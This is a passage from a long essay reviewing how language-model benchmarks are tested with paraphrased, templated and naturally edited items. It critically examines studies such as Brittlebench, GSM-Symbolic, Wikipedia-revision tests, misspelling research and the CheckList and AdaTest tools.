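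Their evidence that the paraphrases kept the meaning is weak. They note that the number of different answers to a question rises steadily as they add wordings. But an extra wording can never reduce that number, so it would rise even with bad paraphrases. They also report that the models averaged 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, which shows only that the two were equally good or equally bad. Romanou and colleagues, by contrast, had three people rate paraphrases by GPT-4o on a five-point scale, and about 98% of the ratings were a four or a five.

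Questions paraphrased by a model may also be unusually easy. In the first *Brittlebench* results, several open models scored higher on the paraphrases than on the original questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may standardise the language, or that text written by a model may be easier for models.

### Separating a fragile model from a hard question

When a model gets some answers right and others wrong, the variation has two sources. Some questions are harder than others, and some wordings of the same question go wrong where others succeed. *Brittlebench* separates the two. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let D stand for the item and P for the wording, with the original counted as one of the wordings. Then

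Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term, the part due to difficulty, is how much the model's average score over all wordings of an item varies from item to item. The second term, the part due to wording, is how much the score varies between wordings of a single item, averaged over the items. The brittleness score is the second term's share of the total.

The two imaginary models from the start, A and B, show how this works. Each answered ten seeds and two variants of each, and each got 23 of the 30 answers right, so the total variance is 23/30 × 7/30, or 0.179, for both. Model A got one of three wordings wrong on seven items. The variance within each of those items is 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.222. Averaged over all ten items, the within-item variance is 0.156, which is 87% of the total. Model B gave a mix of right and wrong answers on only one item, so its brittleness score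 is 12%.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes a simpler report with three accuracies: the share of items the model gets right in every wording, its average accuracy across wordings, and the share of items it gets right in at least one wording. Model A would score 30%, 77% and 100%, and model B would score 70%, 77% and 80%. Both methods need several variants of every item, which take a lot of work to write by hand.

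Romanou and colleagues applied 15 changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Six of the changes alter words or spacing, three pad the question with extra characters, three add material such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and three are paraphrases. The main tests covered two commercial models from 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5) and six open models (three Llama models from 2024 and three Qwen3 models). Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones.

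A harsher set of changes would raise all of these shares, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge, so the shares are comparable only between models that took the same test. Each model also answered each wording only once, so the shares include any randomness in its answers and are upper limits on the effect of wording.

Another problem is that a model that does not know the answer may guess differently each time the wording changes, and the formula counts this as brittleness. On MMLU and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, wording accounted for more than half of the variance. Romanou and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are similarly competent on these tests and now differ mainly in robustness. For the weaker models, guessing on hard questions seems at least as likely an explanation.

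### How far accuracy fell

*Brittlebench* put the largest fall in accuracy at about 12% when it was first published in March 2026, and at about 21% in a later revision. The two figures are not comparable because the first version took the open models' answers from the probabilities they assigned to the options, while the revision describes a set-up in which models can reason before they answer. Qwen3-32B scored 54.76% on the unchanged questions in the first version and 81.53% in the revision.

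The table gives some of the revised results, averaged over the six benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | Unchanged | Typos | Random spaces | Quotation marks | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 74.36 | 72.15 | 76.77 | 78.71 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 64.65 | 69.47 | 73.20 | 69.42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 73.99 | 80.06 | 76.89 | 81.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 58.92 | 60.92 | 59.76 | 65.83 |
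| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 34.16 | 34.06 | 21.87 | 46.71 |

Models differ in which changes hurt them most, and an average over all the changes would hide this. The performance of GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, dropped most with typos, while that of Claude Opus 4.5 dropped most with random spaces.

The headline figure of 21% matches the smallest Llama model, which lost half its score when the rule put quotation marks around the question. With worked examples in the prompt, the same model scored 10.67% on these variants. Guessing would score 20% to 25%, so many of its responses probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read. The model did fail, but more at formatting its answers than at understanding the questions.

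Changes to words and spacing also reduced Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval, a test that asks for short programs, from 37.20% to 0.92%. The models often copied the errors into their code, writing names such as "numbe r" that stop it from running and that a human programmer would have fixed.

In a separate test of Claude Opus 4.5 on three of the word-level changes, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average drop only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 percentage points.

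These drops count against the models only if the altered questions keep the same answers. Three experts checked this on 35 items for each benchmark and each of the four riskiest changes: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. They judged whether each change had removed or altered something a reader needs to reach the listed answer. Their raw agreement was 89.2%, with a kappa of 0.714. GPT-5 then judged 100 items for each combination of benchmark and change, and found only five failures among 2,400. It agreed with the experts on 94% of items.

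These figures are hard to reconcile. A raw agreement of 89.2% with a kappa of 0.714 implies that each expert rejected about a quarter of the items. A judge that rejected almost none could not have agreed with them 94% of the time. The statistics may come from different calculations or samples. The number of items the experts rejected would resolve the discrepancy, but Romanou and colleagues do not report it.

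### New words and new word order

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* compared two kinds of change. A language model replaced words with synonyms in one version of each test, and the parser-based rules changed the sentence structure in another. On MMLU, synonyms lowered the 23 models' accuracy far more than new structures did. The gap was much smaller on SQuAD, a reading test in which the model finds the answer in a passage. There, synonyms lowered the average F1 score by 3.38 points and new structures by 2.72.

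A difference in method may explain part of this. The rewriting model was instructed to leave the answer unchanged in SQuAD passages, but it could rewrite the answer options in MMLU. In a question about Abraham Maslow, it changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", although it had been instructed to keep technical terms. Only the first phrase is an established term in psychology. If many options changed like this, the fall on MMLU partly reflects how well models recognise reworded terms.

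The paper also finds that larger models lost more accuracy to synonyms on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. On SQuAD and a clinical test called AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less. The MMLU result is less surprising because the smallest models scored close to or below chance on the original questions, so they had almost no accuracy to lose.

### Whether rankings survive

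Many people use benchmarks only to choose between models, so a change in the ranking matters more to them than a fall in every score. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open models on each benchmark before and after each change, and the order differed in 63% of cases. Lunardi and colleagues found that their ranking of 34 models stayed much the same under paraphrase.

Much of this disagreement comes from how the studies measured stability. Lunardi and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. It was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. But 34 models form 561 pairs, and tau can be 0.9 even if 28 of those pairs reverse. Romanou and colleagues count a single reversal as a changed ranking. By that standard, the rankings in Lunardi and colleagues' study probably changed too.

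How much a ranking changes also depends on how far apart the models score. In the larger study, average accuracy ranged from 24%, about the level of guessing, to 87%. No paraphrase will move a model from the bottom of that range to the top, but models that score within a point of each other can swap places after almost any change, including a change in which questions the test contains. *Benchmark^2* (2026) offers a baseline for this by drawing 100 random samples of items from a benchmark, ranking the models on each, and averaging Kendall's tau over all pairs of rankings. The 63% figure comes without such a baseline.

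The two studies also made different changes to the inputs. Romanou and colleagues report a rank correlation for each type of change. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six models would give a correlation of 0.94. Without worked examples in the prompt, free paraphrases averaged 0.89, fairly close to the result of Lunardi and colleagues. The lowest figures, 0.63 and 0.67, came from padding with line breaks and quotation marks.

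Padding is the same for every question, so if it lowers a model's score, the loss adds up over the whole test. Paraphrases differ from question to question, so their effects partly cancel. Lunardi and colleagues increased this cancelling by drawing 1,000 mixtures of wordings and ranking the models by their median scores. *State of What Art?* (2024) reworded the general instruction that comes before every item, which, like padding, changes the whole test in the same way. It found pairs of valid paraphrases that produced very different model rankings. However, these examples are extreme because it picked the pairs that agreed least, and it tested each instruction on only 100 items.

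*Same Meaning, Different Scores* fits this account. Kendall's tau was 0.98 and 0.99 on MMLU, which has more than 15,000 questions and a wide spread of scores. On SQuAD, with a sample of 1,000 questions, it was 0.93 for synonyms and 0.87 for structure, and on AMEGA, with 135 questions, it was 0.89 and 0.87. The paper concludes that leaderboards for complex tasks are unstable, but small tests and models with similar scores would produce the same pattern. Its example is GPT-4.1 Nano, which fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD, but the four models that overtook it had been at most 0.4 points behind on the score used for the ranking.

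A leaderboard is therefore a reasonable guide to which models are much better than others, however the prompts are worded, but it doesn't reliably order models that are only a point or two apart. A tester who cares about that order should rank the models on many variants.

### Different changes under one name

Comparing results across studies is harder still, because researchers tend to write their own versions of the same change. "Typos" in one paper may be a different edit from "typos" in another. *perturber* itself has several typo rules, including one that alters characters at random and another that imitates human mistakes such as slips to a neighbouring key, doubled letters and common misspellings. A model could easily be robust to one and not the other.

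As a remedy, it proposes a shared catalogue in which each change has a fixed name, fixed settings and one implementation. In its tests, all 63 rules that do not call a language model gave identical output over 20 repeats. The record also has to include the order of changes, because capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while merging them first gives "Helloworld". For ten changes, the catalogue includes an optional link to the original *Brittlebench* code, so a tester can run and compare both implementations.

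A change with a fixed definition can still alter the meaning of a text. A language model acting as judge classified all formatting and padding changes as preserving meaning, but only 74% of word-level changes. GPT-5's figure for *Brittlebench* was 99.8%, but that check was more lenient because it asked whether the answer stayed the same, not whether the meaning did. The 74% also comes from a trial of the method on just six input texts, so it is not a reliable estimate.

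*perturber* illustrates why testers should keep the result for every item. One of its rules swaps commonly confused words, such as "their" and "there". On a science test, this barely changed each model's accuracy, but it changed about 50 of each model's answers, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

### Templates that recompute the answer

The main objection to using programs is that almost all the changes described so far are meant to keep the answer the same, so a model that repeats memorised answers will pass. As Gardner and colleagues argued, reliably editing an input so that its correct answer changes takes someone who can do the task.

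For problems with a calculable answer, templates get round the objection. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 school arithmetic questions into templates. In one of them, a cook peels a certain number of shrimps a minute and fries a certain number in a batch, and the question is how long a given total will take. The template works like those of Štefánik and colleagues, with blanks for the name, the food and the numbers. It also has conditions, such as that the total must divide evenly into batches, and gives the solution as a formula:

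time = total / peeled per minute + (total / batch size) × minutes per batch

A program can change the numbers in a word problem and compute the correct answer to each new version. For example, if a cook peels 5 shrimps a minute and fries them in batches of 20 that take 8 minutes each, 100 shrimps take 20 minutes to peel and 40 to fry, or 60 in total. If the cook peels 12 a minute and fries batches of 40 in 15 minutes each, 120 shrimps take 10 + 45, or 55 minutes.

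Mirzadeh and colleagues required the original numbers to satisfy each template's conditions and give the original answer, and they had a person read ten random problems from each template. After testing the models, they reviewed every problem that fewer than two models had solved. They also kept the numbers close to the original ranges so that the arithmetic would not get harder.

GSM-Symbolic generated 50 versions of each of 100 math questions, giving 50 parallel tests. For 21 of 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier, the score on the original questions was higher than the middle of the range of scores on the new versions. One explanation is that the original questions had leaked into the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

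They also stress that scores varied between the 50 tests by more than 12 points for one model and about 15 for another. Chance alone could produce gaps this large. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem independently, the best and worst of 50 such tests will typically differ by about 18 points. The variation still shows that the models did not always solve some templates and always fail the rest, because then all 50 scores would have been the same.

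Filling a template's blanks at random can miss the variants that a model handles worst. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) combines templates with a search for these variants. It compares a model's internal activity as it answers a variant with its activity on variants of the same template that it answered correctly. The search changes one blank at a time and keeps the versions whose activity differs most. On arithmetic, finance and engineering templates, it found drops in accuracy up to five times larger than random filling did. The models tested were from 2024, and some of the variants may be harder only because their arithmetic is more awkward.

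A program can fill in a template only where a formula gives the answer. This works for mathematics and parts of finance and engineering, but not for judging whether a film review is sarcastic. Every version of a template is also solved by the same method, so templates cannot produce anything like the hard variants of Huang and colleagues, which need a different method.

Language models can also write the templates, but a mistake in a template carries over to the problems generated from it. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) describes TemplateGSM, for which GPT-4 wrote 7,473 templates that yield about 7.47 million problems. The paper says that checking the solutions by program guarantees their correctness, but the check guarantees only the arithmetic. If GPT-4 wrote a formula that doesn't match the story in the problem, the template will produce about a thousand problems with wrong answers,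 all of which will pass the check.

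## The case for variants taken from edits and errors people already made

Anyone who writes variants, or a program to produce them, has to choose the changes in advance by guessing what might confuse a model. The test will miss any weakness they didn't anticipate.

Mined variants are changes people had already made, such as a Wikipedia editor's revision of a paragraph or a typist's misspelling of a word. These people weren't trying to fool a model or illustrate a theory, so if a model answers correctly before the change and fails after it, the failure is hard to dismiss as the product of an artificial test.

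Mined changes also occur at natural rates, so a tester who collects edits without looking at how models respond can estimate how often ordinary editing causes a failure. The edits from an attack algorithm cannot be used for this estimate because the algorithm keeps only those that caused failures.

### Two revisions of one paragraph

Wikipedia stores the old versions of its articles, and many reading tests take their passages from it. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, combined these two facts into a method:

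1. Download the complete revision history of each article that supplied a passage to the benchmark.
2. Compare each revision with the one just before it, and keep the pairs of paragraphs in which an editor modified existing text. Both versions must be longer than 500 characters.
3. Search the older paragraphs for the benchmark's passages. If a passage turns up in several pairs, pick one pair at random.
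4. Put the newer paragraph in place of the passage and leave the question and answer key alone. Keep the question only if every answer in the key still appears in the new paragraph.
5. Run the model on the remaining questions, once with the old paragraph and once with the new, and calculate the relative change in its score.

They applied this to nine reading tests and 42 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Two of the tests were versions of SQuAD. Version 2.0 adds questions that the passage does not answer, and the model has to recognise these questions.

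The edits did little harm to performance on SQuAD. Sixteen older BERT-like models lost between 0.2% and 1.0% of their F1 score on version 1.1, and between 0.4% and 1.5% on version 2.0. The largest loss on the answerable questions alone was 3.06%. Scores for the newer language models that Wu and colleagues ran on the full sets changed by less than 1.4% in either direction, except for Falcon-7B's, which fell by 5.38% on version 2.0.

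These small figures are the most informative in the study because nobody chose the edits for their effect. They suggest that an ordinary edit to a Wikipedia paragraph rarely stopped a model of that period from finding an answer that was still in the text.

Some edits did cause failures, and the researchers looked for what those edits had in common. Annotators sorted the edits by purpose, such as copy editing, adding content or vandalism. The mix of purposes was much the same whether the models had failed or succeeded, and the size of the edit made almost no difference. The position of the edit mattered more. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of cases where every model stayed correct, but in only 34.5% of cases where at least one model went wrong.

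### What the challenge sets measure

Wu and colleagues built two harder challenge sets from the SQuAD edits. For each pair of paragraphs, they counted how many of the sixteen older models answered a question correctly on one version and wrongly on the other, and dropped questions for which the count was zero. They treated whichever version caused more failures as the altered one, even if it came first. The resulting sets contain 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and 442 from SQuAD 2.0.

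GPT-4o's score fell from 93.16% to 85.9% on one set and from 80.09% to 75.11% on the other, relative drops of 7.79% and 6.22%. It answered 17 fewer of the 234 questions correctly on the first set and 22 fewer of the 442 on the second. Weaker models lost more, up to 28.28% for Falcon-7B on the version 2.0 set.

GPT-4o was not used in the selection, so its losses suggest that very different models have trouble with some of the same edits. One of the paragraphs lists business leaders who studied at the University of Chicago, and the question is which of them was chief executive of Goldman Sachs. The answer is Jon Corzine. An editor added nine names to the list, including two former chief operating officers of Goldman Sachs, and GPT-3.5 changed its answer to one of them. Although the editor was only extending the list, the additions misled the model as a deliberate trick question might.

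The size of the drops is harder to interpret. Selecting examples because certain models fail on them guarantees a drop for those models and makes one likely for any model that behaves similarly. The 7.79% therefore doesn't estimate how often edits cause failures. The full sets provide that estimate, which is far lower.

Faulty items could also account for part of the drop. Two people answered questions on 210 edited SQuAD 2.0 paragraphs for which at least one older model had been right before the edit and wrong after it, and a third person settled their disagreements. They gave the expected answer in 86% of cases, with a kappa of 0.77, so most of the failures were genuine model errors. People also failed in the other 14%, but they saw only the edited paragraphs, so some of these questions may have been just as unclear before the edit.

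But 14% is roughly twice GPT-4o's relative drop on either set. If the challenge sets contain a similar share of faulty items, a model's score could fall as much as GPT-4o's did just by the model reading the new paragraphs correctly.

### Words that survive when the answer does not

The method's validity depends on its fourth step, which checks only that the words of the answer are still in the paragraph. Suppose a passage says that Anna Ruiz designed a bridge and Paul Chen built it, and the question asks who designed it. If an editor corrects the passage by swapping the names, "Anna Ruiz" still appears, so the question passes the check even though the answer key is now wrong.

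Unanswerable questions have the opposite problem, because an edit can supply the missing answer. Wu and colleagues quote a passage describing Jacksonville's urban sprawl after World War II. The question is what the city suffered from after World War I, so the correct response is "unanswerable". A vandal then changed the war in the passage, apparently to World War I, and two models switched from "unanswerable" to "rapid urban sprawl". If the edited passage does refer to World War I, both new answers are correct but were scored as failures.

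The method's largest drops came from other reading tests. The table gives the average for 13 language models.

| Test | Task | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no | 3.89% |
| HotpotQA | Combine facts from several articles | 4.71% |
| TyDi QA | Answer questions from people seeking information | 8.62% |
| AdversarialQA (three sets) | Answer questions written to defeat an earlier model | 11.02% to 12.67% |
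| DROP | Count, sort and calculate | 22.24% |

Wu and colleagues conclude from the last row that natural edits significantly impair models' ability to reason over numbers and events. DROP is also the dataset where checking that the answer's words survive an edit is least reliable. Suppose a match report mentions field goals of 42 and 38 yards, and the question asks how much longer the first was. The answer is 4. If an editor corrects the 42 to 45, the answer becomes 7, but the edited paragraph still passes the check if a "4" appears anywhere else in it.

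The validity test covered only SQuAD 2.0, so its 86% doesn't measure validity on DROP. Results for individual models are also erratic. Of two Llama 3.2 models, the larger lost 7.83% and the smaller 43.23%. Until people answer the edited DROP questions, the 22.24% loss could be due mostly to fragility or mostly to outdated answer keys.

### Real misspellings in machine translation

The revision method extends older work on spelling. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested translation programs on mistakes people really make. They collected French errors from Wikipedia corrections, German errors from Wikipedia and language learners, and Czech errors from essays by non-native speakers. They then replaced every word in the test sentences that had a known misspelling in this collection, which altered about 40% of the words in French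 and German and 51% in Czech.

The errors lowered one of the tested models' scores on BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one, from 42.54 to 17.42 for French, from 34.79 to 14.02 for German and from 25.99 to 10.20 for Czech. Google Translate scored 38.7 on clean German text and 18.6 on the misspelt version. Running the misspelt text through Google's spelling checker first raised the score only to 25.0.

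The German score was lower with artificial errors than with real ones. It dropped to 9.25 when a program swapped two letters inside every word of four letters or more. The table of real errors changed fewer than half the words, so the two scores do not show which kind of error is more harmful.

They are also a poor guide to ordinary writing, in which far fewer than 40% of words contain a mistake. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, inserted real errors at several rates. Misspelling 2.44% of the German words lowered their model's score by 1.47 BLEU points. Misspelling 39.36% lowered it by 21.71, but no person had written sentences with so many errors.

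### Training on artificial errors and testing on real ones

If artificial and real errors expose the same weakness, a model trained on artificial errors should also handle real ones better. Testers could then use generated variants, which are easier to produce, instead of collecting real ones. The evidence on this is mixed.

Belinkov and Bisk found that training on program-generated errors barely helped their German model handle real ones. The model scored 15.59 on text with real errors after training on scrambled words and keyboard slips, compared with 14.02 after training on clean text and 34.59 after training on real errors. To find out why, they read about 40 of the German errors. In 34%, the writer had spelled the word as it sounds, as in "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and in 32% a letter was missing. Their programs produced neither kind of error.

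However, the comparison favored the model trained on real errors, because the misspellings in its training and test sentences came from the same table. For German, that table covered only 1,344 words, with an average of 2.5 misspellings each. Many of the exact misspellings in the test had therefore already appeared in the training data, and the model could have memorized them.

Two years later Karpukhin and colleagues got a different result for the same task. They trained a translation model on text in which a program had changed 40% of the words by deleting, inserting, replacing or swapping a letter. On German text with real errors at the highest rate, this training raised the model's score from 12.49 to 23.34, regaining half of what it had lost to the errors. Most of the gain depended on deletions, which the earlier study had left out. Without deletions in the training text, the score was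 14.96, while leaving out swaps made hardly any difference.

The training helped only with misspellings. On Reddit posts, it lowered scores by half a point in one direction of translation and raised them by half a point in the other. Posts differ from edited text mainly in their slang, emoticons, new words and abbreviations, such as "catho" for "catholique", and the training had included nothing like these.

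Wu and colleagues also report a benefit for reading comprehension. They retrained six of the older models on real Wikipedia edits, and separately on text altered by each of 13 programs that changed letters or words. Both kinds of training generally made the models more robust to real edits, and the artificial changes sometimes helped more. Wu and colleagues contrast this with Belinkov and Bisk's result. The difference in task cannot fully explain the contrast, because Karpukhin and colleagues had already found a benefit in translation. The choice of artificial errors seems to matter more.

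The reading result has a flaw. The researchers measured the improvement on the challenge sets, which they had built from the same models' failures before retraining. A retrained model makes somewhat different mistakes, so its performance should drop less on those questions even if it has learned nothing about edits.

The figures fit this explanation fairly well. After training on real edits, DeBERTa-large's drop on the SQuAD 1.1 challenge set shrank from 15.16% to 11.23%, while RoBERTa-large's grew slightly, from 11.91% to 12.19%. Flan-T5 XL, which was not used in the selection and had none of this training, dropped 11.05%. To separate the two effects, a tester could retrain each model on the unedited data from a different random starting point and measure how much of the improvement still appears. For now, the evidence that training on artificial errors helps models handle real ones is better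 for spelling in translation than for edits in reading tests.

### A collection of typing errors

In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) built WikiTypo, a newer collection in six languages. They compared revisions of Wikipedia pages and listed the words that editors had replaced, along with their replacements. They kept a pair if the two words differed by a single character, had at least two characters each and contained no special characters. After inspecting 320,000 pages, they had 9,370 pairs for English, and the totals across the six languages ranged from 3,300 for Hindi to 15,000 for German.

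To make a test, a program picks words at random in each sentence and replaces them with misspellings from the collection. By default, it can change up to a fifth of the words, with a maximum of four. In the English inference test, it changed 14% of the words, or nearly four per premise-hypothesis pair.

The nine models in the study date from 2018 to 2023. Their accuracy on inference fell by 4.4 to 6.5 percentage points, averaged over the languages each model supports. Their accuracy at identifying the purpose of a user's command, such as playing an album, fell by less than one point. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to length, because longer texts receive more errors. For the third task, finding names in short texts, they used a program that imitates keyboard slips, because misspelt names are rare in the edit history. Their main result, an average fall of 2.3 to 4.3 points,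 therefore combines real and simulated errors.

The one-character rule also allows pairs that are not misspellings. In one printed example, the German "hören" (to hear) becomes "hörten" (heard), a correct word in another tense. The editor may well have been correcting grammar or changing the meaning. In an inference test, a few such swaps could change the right answer.

Errors that produce another real word also deserve attention because they can mislead a model that handles other alterations well. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, notes that "users do not type like benchmark questions." Native speakers had tried altered questions on an earlier Jais model, which nearly always recovered the intended meaning except when one real word had replaced another. Spelling checkers accept these errors, so many of them probably reach models in practice. They are also the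 hardest to mine, because nothing in the word itself marks it as a mistake.

### What the records leave out

An edit history contains only mistakes that someone saved and someone later fixed, so it misses the many slips people correct as they type. The mistakes it does contain depend on who was typing and on what device. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (2025) describes a benchmark of typing errors by young adults, elderly people and people with Parkinson's disease on several kinds of keyboard. The types and frequencies of error vary across these groups and keyboards, and Wikipedia's editors are unlikely to represent them all.

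A collection of real edits can miss many typing errors in Japanese. People usually type a word's pronunciation in Roman letters, and software converts it into Japanese characters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) gives the example of "sanka", which the software converts to the word for participation. If someone types "sanak" by mistake, the software produces two unrelated characters followed by a stray "k". A rule that accepts only one-character differences would reject this pair. The writer of an encyclopedia article would also notice the error and fix it before saving, though someone typing quickly to a chatbot might not.

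Existing collections of Japanese errors, mined from Wikipedia and GitHub, pair mistakes with corrections but include no questions, so Mibayashi and Ohshima simulated errors in existing multiple-choice tests instead. Typing slips consistently lowered the accuracy of their eleven models, while wrong words that sound the same as the intended ones had relatively little effect. That seems to conflict with the experience of the Jais developers, but the answer options in the Japanese tests were left intact and may have helped the models guess the intended word. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) also simulates errors, with a program that generates typing slips from each language's keyboard layout. Simulation can cover errors that are missing from every archive, but it again relies on a designer's idea of what people do.

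Longer edits are limited mainly by their source. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the revision method works only for benchmarks with passages from Wikipedia. Most emails, exam questions and requests to chatbots have no public history of changes. The method also discards every edit that removes the listed answer, which excludes most natural variants that change the correct answer, such as an updated population figure.

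Real edits also tend to change several things at once. In one revision of a paragraph on construction projects, the editor moved the last sentence to the front and shortened it, reworded a sentence on cash flow, and changed the claim that fraud is "notoriously prevalent" in the industry to say that it is an occasional issue. The older models all answered the question correctly on both versions. If one had failed, it would have been unclear whether the order, the wording or the new claim was responsible. A contrast set or a fixed rule would have changed one of these at a time.

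Finally, a language model has probably trained on Wikipedia, and its training data may include either revision. Its score can fall after an edit if it memorized the old paragraph, because the new wording is unfamiliar, or rise if it memorized the new one. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro studied this in a second paper, *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025). For eight models with public training data, they measured how closely each edited passage resembled the Wikipedia text the model had trained on. They left out questions the model could answer without the passage.

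Models' accuracy generally fell as the resemblance decreased, while people's accuracy showed no consistent decline. On BoolQ, the 2024 model OLMo 2 7B got 71.1% right in the most similar group of passages and 12.5% in the least similar. The second figure is well below the 50% expected from guessing yes or no, probably because of how the questions were filtered. The filter kept only questions the model got wrong without the passage, so a model that ignored the passage would score close to zero. The low score therefore suggests that OLMo mostly stopped using the passage when the text was unfamiliar.

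Wu and colleagues also searched the training data for exact copies of the edited passages and found between 0.18% and 8.69% of them, depending on the model and the benchmark. Such a search misses close copies, and outsiders cannot run it for models like GPT-4o, whose training data is secret.

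## The case for machines proposing and people steering or checking

People can judge the correct answers to the variants they write, but they work slowly. Programs and edit histories supply variants quickly, though the answer key can be wrong for them. One compromise is to have a machine produce the candidates and leave people only the tasks that machines do badly.

Making a test item involves at least four jobs: choosing what weakness to look for, writing the text, working out the correct answer, and judging whether anyone would write such text. Machines can do the writing with little human effort. When GPT-4 drafted the *GSM-Plus* arithmetic variants, annotators left about four-fifths of them unchanged.

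The other jobs are harder to hand over to machines. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to edit film reviews and inference pairs to flip their labels. In a sample checked by hand, about 40% of the labels were wrong. Classifiers trained on the edits still did better on several other datasets, but a test with that many wrong labels would be useless. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a tester has to check some of the output to know how many.

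### Templates and word lists

In CheckList, a testing tool that Ribeiro and colleagues built in 2020, people write templates and a program fills them in. A user might start from "I didn't love the food" and replace parts with blanks for a negation, a positive verb and a thing. With ten entries for each blank, the program can generate 1,000 sentences.

Thinking of words to fill a template's blanks is tedious, so a language model suggests them. For the blank in "I really ___ the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", among others, and the user sorts these into positive, negative and neutral lists. Putting "loved" on the positive list in effect labels every sentence that the program will build with it as positive. At least for short and simple sentences, the sorted lists are therefore enough to supply the answers, without the formula that arithmetic templates need.

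Testing many examples can expose a fault that one or two would hide. One template produced sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is", followed by the question of who the doctor is. When the first name was a man's and the second a woman's, a BERT reading model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. With the sexes swapped, it was wrong only 3.2% of the time. For secretaries, the bias was reversed. From a single sentence, a tester might have concluded that the model mishandled the word "not".

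Ribeiro and colleagues then gave 18 people two hours, including instructions, to find faults in a BERT model for detecting duplicate questions. All had at least intermediate experience with language processing, but only one had worked on this task before. Six worked unaided, six received a list of ten capabilities to consider, such as negation and the order of events, and six received the list plus the templates and suggested words. The table gives averages per person.

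| | Unaided | List only | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults rated worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People with the full tool found almost three times as many faults as those without it, but most of the gain came from the list, which people had written. The templates and suggestions produced 40 times as many examples per test but only 0.7 more faults, a small difference for groups of six. Ribeiro and colleagues report that participants without templates often had the right idea but too few varied examples to reveal the fault. Even so, the study gives stronger evidence that people need help deciding what to test than that they need a machine to write the examples.

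The participants rated the seriousness of their own findings, though a new rater gave nearly identical totals. They also wrote new items instead of changing seeds, so the study doesn't show how well the method produces variants of an existing benchmark.

Ribeiro and colleagues also held a five-hour session with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment model. The team thought of about 30 tests, had time to run about 20, and found many previously unknown faults in a product it had already tested extensively. The team's ideas included hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and implied negation, as in "I wish it was good". The researchers helped implement the tests, and the team held no comparable session without CheckList, so five hours of concentrated attention may explain part of the success.

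### Rounds of suggestions

CheckList users still have to think of every template. AdaTest, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg published in 2022, hands more of that work to a language model:

1. The user enters a few tests and groups them by topic.
2. The language model proposes more tests and topics like them.
3. The user discards invalid proposals, checks how the tested model responds to the rest, and files them.
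4. The language model uses the user's choices and the tested model's behaviour to propose the next batch.

This puts the tested model in the loop, as an attack algorithm does, but a person decides what counts as a failure.

Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, argue that AdaTest gives users too little control. Users supply the first examples, but after that they cannot direct the generator's search and may not understand why it treats two tests as similar. The revised tool, AdaTest++, has a box where users can ask for tests in plain words. It also displays a tree of topics with the number of passes and failures in each, and lets users mark a result "not sure".

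Rastogi and colleagues watched six experts on algorithmic harm use an early version of the tool. One expert noticed that a sentiment model rated "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that any sentence with a cheerful first half might mislead it. The researchers turned the experts' strategies into fill-in-the-blank prompts so that less experienced users could test such guesses too.

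Six practitioners from a technology company then each used AdaTest++ for half an hour. Three looked for bias in a commercial sentiment model and saved an average of 27.6 failures, of which they had written only 5.6 themselves. The other three tested a question-answering bot that ran on GPT-3 and saved an average of 19.6, of which they had written only 7.3. The generator produced the rest.

The best results came when a person suspected a fault and the machine supplied examples to test for it. One user suspected that the bot would invent evidence, and asked GPT-3 to suggest questions that began "Please show me proof that" and ended with something known to be true. When asked to prove that the earth is round, the bot replied that there was no scientific proof. The bot was also GPT-3, so a model can help expose its own faults if a person judges the answers.

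It is less clear whether the new features helped. Users found about 0.8 failures a minute, while Rastogi and colleagues quote 0.6 to 2 for the original AdaTest and 0.2 to 0.5 for CheckList. The earlier users had an easier job, because they were given a topic and some tests to start from, but nobody in the 2023 study used the old tool for comparison. Each failing sentence also counts as a separate failure, although a dozen sentences may reveal the same fault.

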